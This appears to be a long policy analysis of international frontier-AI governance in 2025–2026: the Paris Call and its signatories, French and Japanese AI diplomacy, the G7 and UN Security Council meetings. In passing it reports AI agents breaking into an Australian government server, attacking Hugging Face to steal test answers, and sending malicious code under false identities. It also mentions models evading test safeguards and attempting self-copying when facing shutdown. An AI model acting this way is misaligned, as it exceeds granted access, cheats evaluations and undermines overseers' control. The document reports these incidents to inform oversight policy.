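*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had already made firmer demands in September, for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. The Paris signatories mentioned that appeal in their introduction but adopted neither demand. The Call instead gained the signatures of developers, including American ones whose government did not join. This is a better case for the Call than the one Macron made, because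 a treaty without the United States might not have reached those companies at all.

A defender could add that common tests have to come before common limits, because a limit means little if every tester measures something different. MLex's account offers some support for this, since the one advantage the experts saw in the G7's Hiroshima Process was that it standardised the questions companies had to answer.

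These are decent reasons for leaving out sanctions and, for now, risk limits, but they don't explain the missing dates. The signatories could have promised to open the repository by the end of 2027 without a treaty or any penalty, giving up only the freedom to open it later.

### How well it fits Takaichi's two dangers

Takaichi's argument from borders relied on a premise she did not state in the reported speech, that no country can deal with these dangers alone. The signatories of the Paris Call state explicitly that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks by itself. Like her, they pair protection with innovation, and they offer no more guidance than she did for cases where the two conflict.

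The Call is more useful on loss of control than its critics' summary suggests. Developers must be able to shut down models even in their own laboratories, evaluators are supposed to test for loss of control, and the signatories at least want to hear about control incidents before they cause serious harm. Takaichi had published no instructions to her ministers on this danger, so the Call adds to Japanese policy if Japan did sign, as the list on Government.nl indicates.

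The Call would help against cyberattacks mainly through testing and disclosure, from which governments could learn sooner what a new model can do. But the gangs and hostile states behind most attacks are not signatories, and the governments that signed made no promises about arresting hackers. Developers also did not promise to give defenders early access to their models. Japan spent eight weeks in the spring getting access to Claude Mythos, and a company could make it wait as long next time without breaking any commitment in the Call.

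The Call also differs oddly from Takaichi's plans for faster reporting at home. If a foreign developer's AI agent broke into a Japanese power company, she would expect the power company to report it by evening, but the Call would set no deadline for the developer.

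## Who signed the Paris Call, whether Japan did, and what has followed

Japan probably signed the Paris Call, but two of the governments that signed have published lists of the signatories, and only one list includes Japan.

### The two lists

The Prime Minister of Canada posted a list on the evening of the meeting, on a page last edited at 19:28 Ottawa time (01:28 on 10 November in Paris). The Dutch foreign ministry posted its list on Government.nl at 11:48 Paris time on 10 November. The two lists compare as follows.

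| | Canadian list | Dutch list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn, Cohere, Sakana AI | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |

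Press reports don't settle the matter. Stanciuc named six countries and ten companies on the evening of 10 November, more than nine hours after the Dutch list appeared, but may have been working from an older list. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists the same six countries but cites the Canadian prime minister's office, so it isn't independent confirmation.

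Only Ziegler wrote explicitly that Takaichi did not sign, in an article published on 11 November on Sumikai, a German news site about Japan. The headline makes the broader claim that she does not agree to international rules. Ziegler may have had information from Tokyo, or may just have noticed that Japan was missing from the six-country list. In *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, the Japanese news agency Jiji Press did not say whether she signed. Neither did the British Prime Minister's Office in its account of the call, though it published this before the declaration came out.

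### Why the Dutch list carries more weight

The best available evidence that Japan signed is the Dutch list, which names Japan and comes from the foreign ministry of a country that signed. The Canadian list is just as official, but it carries a note that the statement "remains open to new endorsements and is being updated", so Japan's absence from it is weak evidence that Japan refused to sign.

The timing also makes a late Japanese signature plausible. It was 4:35 a.m. in Tokyo when the Élysée posted the declaration and 9:28 a.m. when Canadian officials last edited their page. A Japanese working day then passed before the Dutch list appeared. If Takaichi's officials still had to clear the final wording with several ministries, they would have done it in those hours. The time difference doesn't explain Sierra Leone, which is in nearly the same time zone as France, but small governments can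 also be slow to reply.

There is good reason to doubt the Dutch list, because its nine states are exactly France and the eight visiting countries on the Élysée's list of participants. An official in The Hague could have mistaken the participants for the signatories. Or France might have prepared a list in advance, assuming everyone would sign, and the Dutch might have posted it without knowing that three governments had not signed.

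The order of the names gives a small reason to doubt both explanations. The Canadian and Dutch lists put Norway before the Netherlands, which is alphabetical in French (*Pays-Bas*) but not in English, so both probably go back to a French original. But the Dutch list also puts Sierra Leone before the United Kingdom, which follows English order. In French, Britain is *Royaume-Uni* and would come first, as it does on the Élysée's list of participants. Somebody seems to have taken the six names in English and added the other three afterwards. The Dutch list of companies also includes three whose heads are not on the participant list, so that part cannot have been copied from it.

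The order of the names and the note on the Canadian page together make a late addition more likely than a mistake. The order alone is weak evidence, because an official could have rearranged the names for some other reason.

Ziegler and the Dutch ministry could both be right. Takaichi might not have signed on Monday 9 November, and Japan might have endorsed the text the next day. A non-binding declaration doesn't need a signing ceremony, and most of the leaders were on a video link, so "signing" may have meant little more than a message from each leader's office. The Dutch page dates every signature to 9 November, but the Canadian page has the same sentence, and whoever added the later names may have left it unchanged.

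The Dutch government lists Japan as a signatory, but according to one news report, Japan did not sign. A statement from Japan's foreign ministry or a dated list from the Élysée would be stronger evidence than the Dutch page.

### Japan's possible reasons

Japan had little reason to refuse. The declaration is non-binding, and it lists the Hiroshima Process, which Japan began, first among the earlier efforts it builds on. Refusing would also have seemed inconsistent with Takaichi's speech, in which she called international cooperation essential.

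Japan might have hesitated for two reasons, though both are inferences and Takaichi's government has stated neither. The United States, Japan's main ally, did not sign, and Japan had depended on American goodwill that spring for access to Claude Mythos. The government was also still reviewing its own AI law, and some officials may not have wanted to promise "strict compliance" with safety standards before deciding what those standards would be. The second concern seems minor, because the promise covers only standards that national authorities have set or recognised.

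### Companies and civil society

Sakana AI, the Tokyo start-up, probably signed. It is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, the reverse of the Japanese government's situation. The other nine companies are in the same order on both lists, so someone may have dropped Sakana AI's name while copying. The company could also have withdrawn overnight, but no source reports that, and its head took part in the meeting.

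If so, all seven companies whose heads are on the Élysée's participant list signed, along with three others. Cohere is a Canadian developer that sells models to businesses, Domyn is an Italian company that does similar business in finance and other regulated industries, and Synthesia is a British company that makes videos with artificial presenters.

Ten companies signed the Call, but many of its duties fall only on "developers of frontier models". Synthesia, which makes training videos, could reasonably say that these duties don't apply to it. The signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models have caused most of the worry, matter more than most of the others combined.

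The four civil-society signatories on the Canadian list each have a named representative:

- **LawZero**, the AI safety organisation of the researcher Yoshua Bengio.
- **SaferAI**, a French group that works on how AI companies manage risk, represented by Henry Papadatos.
- **AI Safety Connect**, which brings diplomats and AI safety specialists together, represented by Nicolas Miailhe.
- **Ifri**, a French institute of international relations, represented by Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde.

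Their absence from the Dutch list probably means nothing, because that list covers only states and companies. Neither list includes CeSIA, the Paris group that complained about the lack of enforcement. Neither includes any universities, although the declaration contains several promises on behalf of "researchers".

### The absent governments and companies

The United States is the most important country missing from both lists, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) reported on 23 October that the White House opposed global governance of AI. That opposition is the most likely reason the United States did not sign, but this is an inference, because the White House was stating a general position and not commenting on the Paris Call.

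The American position against global governance applies only partly to the Call. The signatories created no global authority and left safety standards to national authorities, so an American official could have signed the text without abandoning that position. But the Call also raises the possibility of an international "cooperation mechanism" for incidents, which a government opposed to such bodies may not want to help explore.

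China's absence is somewhat easier to explain because no Chinese leader or company is on the Élysée's list of participants. Macron may not have invited any, or they may have declined. Either way, the Chinese companies that make some of the most capable open-weight models have not made the Call's promises on disclosure or on shutting models down.

Stanciuc names Google and Meta as companies that did not sign, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is on neither list. None of the three is on the list of participants. Google is unlikely to object to voluntary promises in general, because it agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. It may have disliked something in this text or not wanted to send anyone to the meeting. There is even less evidence of Meta's and xAI's reasons. All three could still join, since the Canadian page describes the statement as open.

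### The White House accord

American companies already had a different accord. At the end of September, executives of leading AI and technology firms signed an agreement at the White House to "self-police" their development of AI, according to Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026). Euronews linked the accord to public and political pressure for regulation and to reports of AI systems escaping their confines. A week before the signing, the public had learned that OpenAI's agent had broken into the Australian government server.

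"Morally binding" means roughly what "non-binding" means in diplomacy, so the accord and the Paris Call are about equally weak on enforcement.

A company that polices itself decides what to look for, whether it has found a problem and whom to tell. The Paris Call also leaves companies a lot of room, but it at least gives outside evaluators and national authorities a role. Australia's experience is a good argument against relying on self-policing, because OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records and then took weeks to report it.

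A defender of the American approach could reply that executives who meet the president may feel more pressure to keep a promise than those who join a video call with Macron. The US government also has authority over these companies that France mostly lacks, if it ever decides to use it. This is a fair point, but it depends on the White House wanting to know whether the companies have kept their promises, and a foreign government whose server was breached would still have no part in the arrangement.

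Euronews tagged its report with the names of Donald Trump, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI. The tags suggest that Meta and xAI were closer to the discussion in Washington than to the one in Paris, though they don't prove that any of the executives signed. Zuckerberg and Musk may have seen no need for a second set of promises involving more governments.

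Nothing obvious prevents a company from joining both. The accord is best seen as an alternative for Washington, which could cite it as evidence that companies were acting without an international agreement.

### The four weeks after the meeting

As of early December, it is unclear whether the Paris Call has gained more signatories, a working group has formed, or work on the shared repository has begun. The signatories set no dates for these steps, and four weeks is a short time for any of them.

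The clearest development since the meeting is Britain's plan to put AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency, which follows only partly from the Paris Call. Andy Burnham had already promised this to the UN General Assembly in September. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports that he wanted common global principles and standards to secure transparency and access. He repeated the plan at Macron's meeting.

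On 30 November Burnham gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and some content. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

1. people can intervene when AI goes wrong;
2. developers disclose risks and report incidents;
3. independent bodies check safety;
4. safeguards protect against misuse.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) gives nearly the same list, but its fourth item is directing AI towards beneficial uses. The difference could matter in negotiations, since almost any government will agree to beneficial uses, while safeguards against misuse require time and money from developers. So far the Compact is only a British proposal.

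Most of it overlaps with the Paris Call, but Burnham put more emphasis on the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. The Call doesn't mention this danger by name. Burnham's target date is the G20 summit of November 2027, but he told a parliamentary committee that governments might have to start on safeguards before then. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish technical proposals before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

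Burnham also spoke to Google, which stayed out of the Paris Call. According to Business Quarter, he discussed the proposals with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and planned to talk to Sam Altman of OpenAI. These conversations don't commit Google to anything, but they bring it into a discussion of much the same subjects as the Call.

### Which comes first, national law or international agreement

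Burnham wants international principles first and a dedicated British AI law later, if at all. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive legislation, with duties proportionate to risk. The government replied on 20 November that existing regulators would keep doing much of the work, and it has set no date for an AI bill.

This fits badly with the Paris Call, which Britain has signed, according to the Dutch government. The Call's promise on safety standards relies on national standards. If Britain waits for an international agreement before writing its main rules, and that agreement refers back to national rules, a developer could follow both and still have to do very little. Burnham's reason for waiting is sensible enough, since companies that work in many countries would rather follow one set of rules than twenty. But somebody has to write the first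 set, and the institute's proposals for Miami may be the best chance of that if they include actual tests and thresholds.

Britain is moving faster on ordinary cyber defence. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would cover data centres and managed IT providers, according to EconoTimes. The latest budget includes £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, testing frontier models, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham has acknowledged that the bill doesn't fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

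### Whether the G20 can do better

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It includes the United States and China, so an agreement there would fill the two largest gaps in the Paris list. Most of the Paris signatories have less say in it, however. Of the nine states on the Dutch list, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan are individual members. Finland and the Netherlands are represented through the European Union and Sierra Leone through the African Union, while Norway and Bahrain are outside the group.

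The G20's drawback is that it works by consensus, so a government that objects can usually weaken or block a text. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico report on 4 December, listed American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles to Burnham's plan. Its headline called the plan a "coalition of the willing".

A coalition of the willing is easier to form, because governments that object can stay out. But Macron has already assembled one that doesn't include the United States or China. Burnham could get a stronger text by going ahead without them, or include them and probably settle for one no firmer than the Paris Call. The weaker text might still be worth having if it contained even one duty that the Call lacks, such as a deadline for warning a foreign government about a breach.

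## France's AI diplomacy from the 2025 Paris summit to the Paris Call

Macron's small coalition of November 2026 had little in common with the summit he had hosted in the same city 21 months earlier. Participants from more than 100 countries attended the Paris AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and talked mostly about investment, jobs, energy and wider access to AI. By the autumn of 2026, French ministers were warning about models that break out of their tests. France has publicly explained part of this change, but the rest has to be inferred.

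### The 2025 summit and its statement

The signatories of the summit's statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada also published, set six priorities:

- making AI more accessible, to narrow digital divides;
- making it open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration;
- steering its effects on work;
- making it sustainable;
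- strengthening international cooperation.

They also welcomed a new platform for public-interest AI and an observatory on AI's energy use.

The signatories give security only one short paragraph, in which they praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific risk that paragraph promises to keep addressing is the risk to "information integrity", roughly the risk of false and misleading content. The text doesn't mention cyberattacks or loss of control, the two dangers Takaichi later named.

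Fifty-eight countries signed, including China, India and Japan, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. Some reports give a total of 60 countries because they count the two unions.

Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France, and the EU presented a €200 billion plan, of which €150 billion was to come from large companies, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

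### Why the United States and Britain refused

Britain said it agreed with much of the statement but found that it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Five months later a British minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to another member of the House of Lords. Britain signed the summit's separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

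The British government objected to what the statement left out rather than to any particular passage. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. Some suspected that Britain was simply following Washington, which Downing Street denied.

The United States gave no formal reasons, as the Law Gazette noted. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, reported speculation that American officials also disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. He also cited a report in the Times that Washington had set conditions that the text not refer to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

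If the Times was right, the organisers met only one of these conditions. The final text doesn't mention existential risk, but it mentions the environment and the United Nations. Leaving out existential risk therefore didn't win an American signature, though the organisers had their own reasons for leaving it out.

Britain had refused to sign because it wanted more about security, while the United States had refused because Vance wanted less regulation. The Paris Call of 2026 partly met the British objection, and Britain signed it, according to the Dutch government. The United States again did not sign.

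### The criticism and the organisers' case

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that discussions of risk at the summit were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participants hurriedly organised side events in hotels around Paris to discuss companies' safety frameworks and new security threats. The new *International AI Safety Report* was given a back room. In the opening address, the speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

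He belongs to the AI safety community, whose subject had lost prominence at the summit, so he wasn't a neutral observer. But his details are specific, and the statement's single paragraph on safety supports him. He also found that the summit barely addressed the harm AI was already doing, which is awkward for the organisers because their main defence was that they were making room for such problems.

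Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI, led the preparations. According to Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*, she said the name changed from "safety" to "action" because safety tends to focus on risks and so can hold people back. Safety became one of five themes, alongside AI for the public good, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. Bouverot also thought that companies had already made quite a lot of commitments, and that making these compatible would be more useful than adding new ones. On AI escaping human control, she said before the summit that there was "no evidence of that risk today".

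*France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, describes the summit's intended message as optimism and opportunity. Many people outside the French government also wanted a broader agenda. Some researchers had complained that the focus on catastrophe at Bletchley had overshadowed discrimination and disinformation. In *Expert Comment*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from the safety agenda but thought the summit had missed an opportunity on global governance.

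The case for a broad agenda was reasonable, since a government with no AI industry and few datasets in its own languages has more urgent concerns than a runaway model. But the summit could have had a broad agenda without leaving the safety experts to meet in hotels, and Bouverot's claim about evidence was too strong even then. In December 2024, the evaluation group Apollo Research had tested models in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown, and some tried unsuccessfully to copy themselves to another server. The staged test is some evidence, though not proof, that the same thing would happen in real life.

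Macron already supported AI rules in 2025. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he told the summit. In his closing address he favoured cutting red tape but also said that regulation was necessary for trustworthy AI, according to DW. France's position later changed mostly in which dangers its leaders talked about and how urgent they thought them.

### Évian and the quarrel over access

The week before the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, according to an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek. The order came within two weeks of Anthropic widening access to Claude Mythos, and it made access to frontier models a diplomatic problem. Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised that frontier models could be dangerous, but he criticised the order as nationalist.

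G7 leaders discussed regulation and AI infrastructure with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google over a working lunch on 17 June. Macron also wanted a way around Trump's ban on Anthropic's AI models and had already discussed options with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He led talks on supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners", and a diplomat familiar with his thinking said he planned to push for European access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

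Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that access was in both sides' interest because Americans and Europeans already use each other's technology and have connected financial systems, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). A European bank with unpatched software is therefore a problem for American banks too. Macron said that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment, according to a report on Euronext.

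Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an "international forum" where countries could draw up rules, and asked governments not to leave their responsibilities to companies like his. His appeal made it harder to argue that the industry would never accept international rules, although a company may ask for regulation in the hope of shaping it.

The leaders agreed on rather little. In their joint statement, they said they would ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets.

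Macron went further in his closing remarks. Digi.no's *Macron*, a report from the Norwegian news agency NTB, says he announced that several large democracies, which he didn't name, would start building a platform for common AI standards, including for data security. He wanted international regulation to keep advanced systems away from authoritarian regimes and from individuals who might threaten digital security or society. His argument was about misuse, and he made it before the July incidents.

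The Élysée later presented the November meeting as a continuation of Évian. The meeting clearly kept the format, with heads of government and heads of AI companies in one discussion, but there was less continuity in the subject. Much of the argument in June was about who could use the best models, whereas the Paris Call contains no promise of access for anyone.

### The September call that France did not sign

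Norway and Finland led the next text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which appeared on 21 September during the annual leaders' meeting at the UN General Assembly. It carried the names of leaders and ministers from 20 countries, as well as von der Leyen's. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later, so another may have joined overnight.

The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They then addressed three groups:

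1. **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks.
2. **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. **UN member states** should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

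The third request is the most ambitious. A threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. If a model passed it, governments would have an agreed reason to meet before anyone broke into a network. But the signatories only asked states to "explore" this, and proposed no thresholds.

The signatories also didn't specify who would have the power to require the mandatory testing in their first request. No companies signed the text, so its demands apply to developers who hadn't agreed to them.

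France had not signed. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* called its absence particularly visible, since Germany, Spain, Ireland and the Netherlands had all joined. France's minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented. The article also warned against treating a missing signature as opposition, which is sensible because other leaders could still endorse the text. The United States, China, Britain, India and Japan had not signed either.

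Without an official reason, at least two explanations are plausible. One is diplomatic rivalry, or just timing. France was about to hold its own event at the UN, and by 15 September Journal du Net's *Le Conseil de sécurité de l'ONU devrait se réunir la semaine prochaine* (2026) was describing AI as a UN priority with French backing. France may not have wanted to be the twenty-second signatory to someone else's text when it was about to take the lead itself.

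The other possibility is that France disliked the content. Mandatory testing would also apply to Mistral AI. The Paris Call, which France drafted or at least hosted, includes neither mandatory testing before release nor a new institution. But France could have left these out to get American companies to sign, so the omissions are weak evidence of what Macron himself wanted.

The Canadian list of Paris Call signatories names five countries besides France, all of which had signed the September call. Three more countries appear only on the Dutch list, and none of them was among the September call's launch signatories. Macron seems to have built much of his November coalition from countries whose own appeal he hadn't joined.

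### The Security Council meeting

Two days after the September call, the UN Security Council met to discuss AI at France's request. France is a permanent member and held the Council's rotating presidency that month, so it had unusual influence over the agenda.

In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article for the French journal Le Grand Continent, foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot wrote that France had called the meeting because of particularly serious accidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that summer, despite both companies' promises to make their models more secure. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the exercise they were working on. In other cases, versions of Anthropic's Claude that should not have had internet access entered a company's systems without permission and tried to send out malicious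 code under false identities.

Barrot concluded that models can act outside the limits their designers set, and that they are a very real threat when they do. He added that it would be naive to think France knew about every incident. His position differs sharply from Bouverot's "no evidence" in 2025, though both statements came from the same presidency. Barrot was already foreign minister during the Paris summit.

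He summoned Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which he described as a Franco-American platform. Altman attended in New York and the other two took part remotely. The choice of guests was clever because Delangue ran Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked. The choice also gave France a direct interest in the case.

The executives warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves and escape human control, according to *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »*, a report on the French site Developpez, and Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. He also promised to slow Anthropic's development unilaterally, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *IA : les patrons d’Anthropic et OpenAI appellent à la vigilance* (2026).

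Barrot called the meeting the first step in an international effort to regulate AI that would take time but was "irreversible". That word is too confident. Unlike the Paris Call, the Council can bind states, but the United States and China each have a veto, so the Council is very unlikely to impose rules on American or Chinese developers that their own governments reject.

American resistance was visible almost at once. On 25 September, Saillofest (2026) reported in *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* that Washington was refusing to let Anthropic and OpenAI submit their latest models for independent evaluation, and that the American government would get access first. This might help explain why the developers' promise on independent evaluation in the Paris Call is so heavily qualified. The qualifications let an American company sign without defying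 its government. There is no public drafting history to confirm this explanation.

### What explains the change

The incidents are the best-documented reason, since Barrot himself cited them as the reason for the September meeting. Officials can leave less flattering motives out of their published explanations, but the incidents did happen and the dates fit.

They can't explain everything, because Macron was already calling for international regulation in Évian, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. By then Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, and he spoke about keeping advanced systems from people who would threaten digital security. New capabilities are therefore also a documented reason, at least for his concern about misuse.

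The American ban on foreign access probably mattered as well. Macron is on record as wanting to get around the ban. He could reasonably have concluded that Washington would share dangerous models only with countries that could show they handled them safely, so common security standards would also help France get access. But the public record doesn't show that he reasoned this way.

The October cyberattack on French supermarkets, which France blames on Iran, is a weaker explanation. It came after both Évian and the Security Council meeting, so it cannot have started the change. It may have made the November meeting feel more urgent, and it was easier for French voters to picture than a stolen database. But there is no documented link between the attack and Macron's decision to hold the meeting.

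Domestic politics is the most speculative of the possible causes. Macron's second term ends in May 2027 and he cannot run for a third in a row, so he has an incentive to leave an international legacy. That could explain the pace of French diplomacy in 2026, but not the choice of subject, since he could have sought a legacy in AI investment, as he did in 2025. France's G7 and Security Council presidencies also don't explain the choice, though they gave him places to raise the issue.

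Stronger models and the dispute over access most likely made frontier AI a security matter for France by June. The summer's incidents then probably added loss of control to a discussion that had mostly been about misuse and supply.

### Building European AI at the same time

France still has the industrial aims it had in 2025. On 2 December 2026, just over three weeks after the Paris Call, France and six other countries announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists the other founders as Finland, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. They plan to pool public computing capacity with private investment and create a laboratory for "sovereign" AI research, which roughly means research that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers.

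The same day, Macron hosted a "Tech Creators" summit, and the Élysée published another "Paris call", this one for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness. It has nothing to do with the safety declaration of November, though the similar names will surely cause some confusion. Eight European groups, including Mistral AI, Airbus and BMW, also pledged to speed up AI, with projects that might yield up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026). (Companies announcing a new alliance have little reason to choose a low estimate.)

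The two aims arguably support each other, and some of the people most worried about AI risk also want more countries to be able to build advanced AI. In November 2025, two members of the Paris Peace Forum (2025) co-signed a note calling for mid-sized economies to cooperate on frontier AI. According to the note, countries without their own advanced models, or the hardware to train them, will have to choose between dependence and weakness. Its contributors included Yoshua Bengio and CeSIA, which later criticized the Paris Call as too weak.

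Their position makes sense because a state with its own laboratory has engineers who can tell whether a foreign company's safety claims are plausible, and an order from Washington can't cut off its access to its own models. It may also have more influence in negotiations. France spent part of the Évian summit asking for models that another government had withheld, which put it in a weaker position to propose rules for the companies that made them.

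The argument against is that a government with a national champion to protect becomes less willing to regulate it. France has already lobbied alongside Mistral for softer rules in the EU's AI Act. More frontier laboratories also mean more places where something can go wrong and more competitors with a reason to hurry. A promise to "speed up AI" is mostly about adoption in factories and offices, which carries different risks from training a frontier model, but a new research laboratory could end up racing OpenAI and Anthropic.

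For now the conflict is mostly potential, because the Paris Call requires so little of France. The two aims would conflict if, say, the EFAI laboratory had a strong model ready and outside evaluators wanted three more months to test it, while an American competitor was about to release its own. French officials would then have to choose between delaying the launch and cutting the testing short. A decision to publish a model's weights could cause a similar dispute.

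Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Poland are founders of EFAI but appear on neither list of Paris Call signatories, so most of the governments behind the new laboratory have not made the Call's promises, nor has the laboratory itself. France could ask the laboratory to accept independent evaluation and a working shutdown mechanism from the start, while it has no finished model to delay and no investor waiting for a release.

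## Japan's AI diplomacy and its plan to host an AI summit

France changed course on AI between 2025 and 2026, but Japan has mostly kept to the approach it chose in 2023. Japan helps write common rules, keeps them voluntary and tries to get as many countries and companies as possible to adopt them. Takaichi also wants to host an AI summit. Almost a year after she first told officials to arrange one, it has no date, and another country has taken the year officials first aimed for.

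### The Hiroshima Process

The G7 leaders started the Hiroshima Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, to work out international rules for generative AI, which produces text, images and code. By December they had endorsed two main texts, according to *AI Diplomacy*, an overview by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. One is a set of guiding principles for everyone who develops, supplies or uses advanced AI, and the other is a code of conduct for the organisations that develop it.

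The code has eleven points. Among other things, developers should look for risks before release and for misuse afterwards, publish what their systems can and can't do, share information about incidents, protect their models from theft, and mark AI-made content where they can. The principles cover the same ground more briefly and add a twelfth point on responsible use. Much of the Paris Call resembles the 2023 code.

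Since February 2025, developers have been able to report publicly on how they follow the code by answering standard questions, such as how they identify risks. The OECD publishes the answers on its website, so a ministry choosing between two suppliers can compare them. But reporting is voluntary and developers describe their own conduct, so an impressive answer may not reflect good practice.

Nineteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, took part in the first round in April 2025. Answers from 31 organisations to a revised questionnaire came out on 2 October 2026, according to 春夏冬. Seven organisations in each round were Japanese, so all the net growth came from abroad. 春夏冬 sees the flat Japanese figure as a weakness. It is a bit embarrassing for the country that started the process, but the models that worry governments most come from foreign companies, so foreign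 reports are probably more useful.

Little public evidence shows whether reporting has changed what developers do. Testing this would require comparing a company's answers with its actual practice, ideally before and after it began to report. OpenAI reported in 2025, but the next year it took weeks to notice that its agent had broken into the Australian Medicare website. A company can therefore file a report and still monitor its agents badly, but this one failure doesn't prove that the reports are useless, since OpenAI might have done worse without them.

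Countries outside the G7 can join the Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024 for governments that support the spirit of the process. In August 2026 its members were 69 countries and the European Union. A parallel group for companies and other organisations had 52 members in October. Joining the Friends Group requires almost nothing of a government, so the group's size is better evidence of Japan's diplomatic reach than of safer AI.

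### A law without fines

Japan takes the same approach at home. The AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed in May 2025, asks companies to cooperate with government policy and sets no fines. Under Article 16, the government can study how AI is developing, analyse cases in which it has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance.

In a paper from early 2026, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, Japan's Cabinet Office sorted the main powers by their approach to AI. In its scheme, the United States avoids regulation and promotes exports, the EU regulates by law, and China relies on state control. The scheme is crude, but it fairly describes Japan as encouraging voluntary action, or "soft law".

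The approach also suits the government's stated aim, in its official English texts, of becoming "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The more specific Japanese wording means the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. Because the government has promised to make AI development easy in Japan, it will probably not lead a campaign for binding international rules.

The policy shifted somewhat in 2026. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026), dated 14 July, the government described the risks as "considerably more complex and serious" now that AI agents were spreading. It promised to keep reviewing its rules, including the AI Promotion Act, and to test frontier models for threats to national security. It will also collect information about AI incidents centrally and use it to encourage ministries to review their own rules "voluntarily".

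The promise to test models depends on Japan's AI safety institute, AISI, which was short of staff and technical capacity at the start of the year. The Cabinet Office was unusually frank about this in its paper. AISI had 31 staff, some of whom also had other jobs, while its British counterpart had more than 200. It could not build its own testing tools or evaluate models itself, so it mostly wrote guides for companies. It also did not check models for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to get into a model or change what it does.

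Takaichi had ordered in December 2025 that AISI's staff be increased to about 200. Her party proposed 60 as a first step, and a supplementary budget provided 8.8 billion yen, partly for a test environment and computing power. In July the government was still promising to recruit. Until AISI has enough staff, Japan will depend heavily on other countries' institutes for the evaluations that the Paris Call is meant to make comparable.

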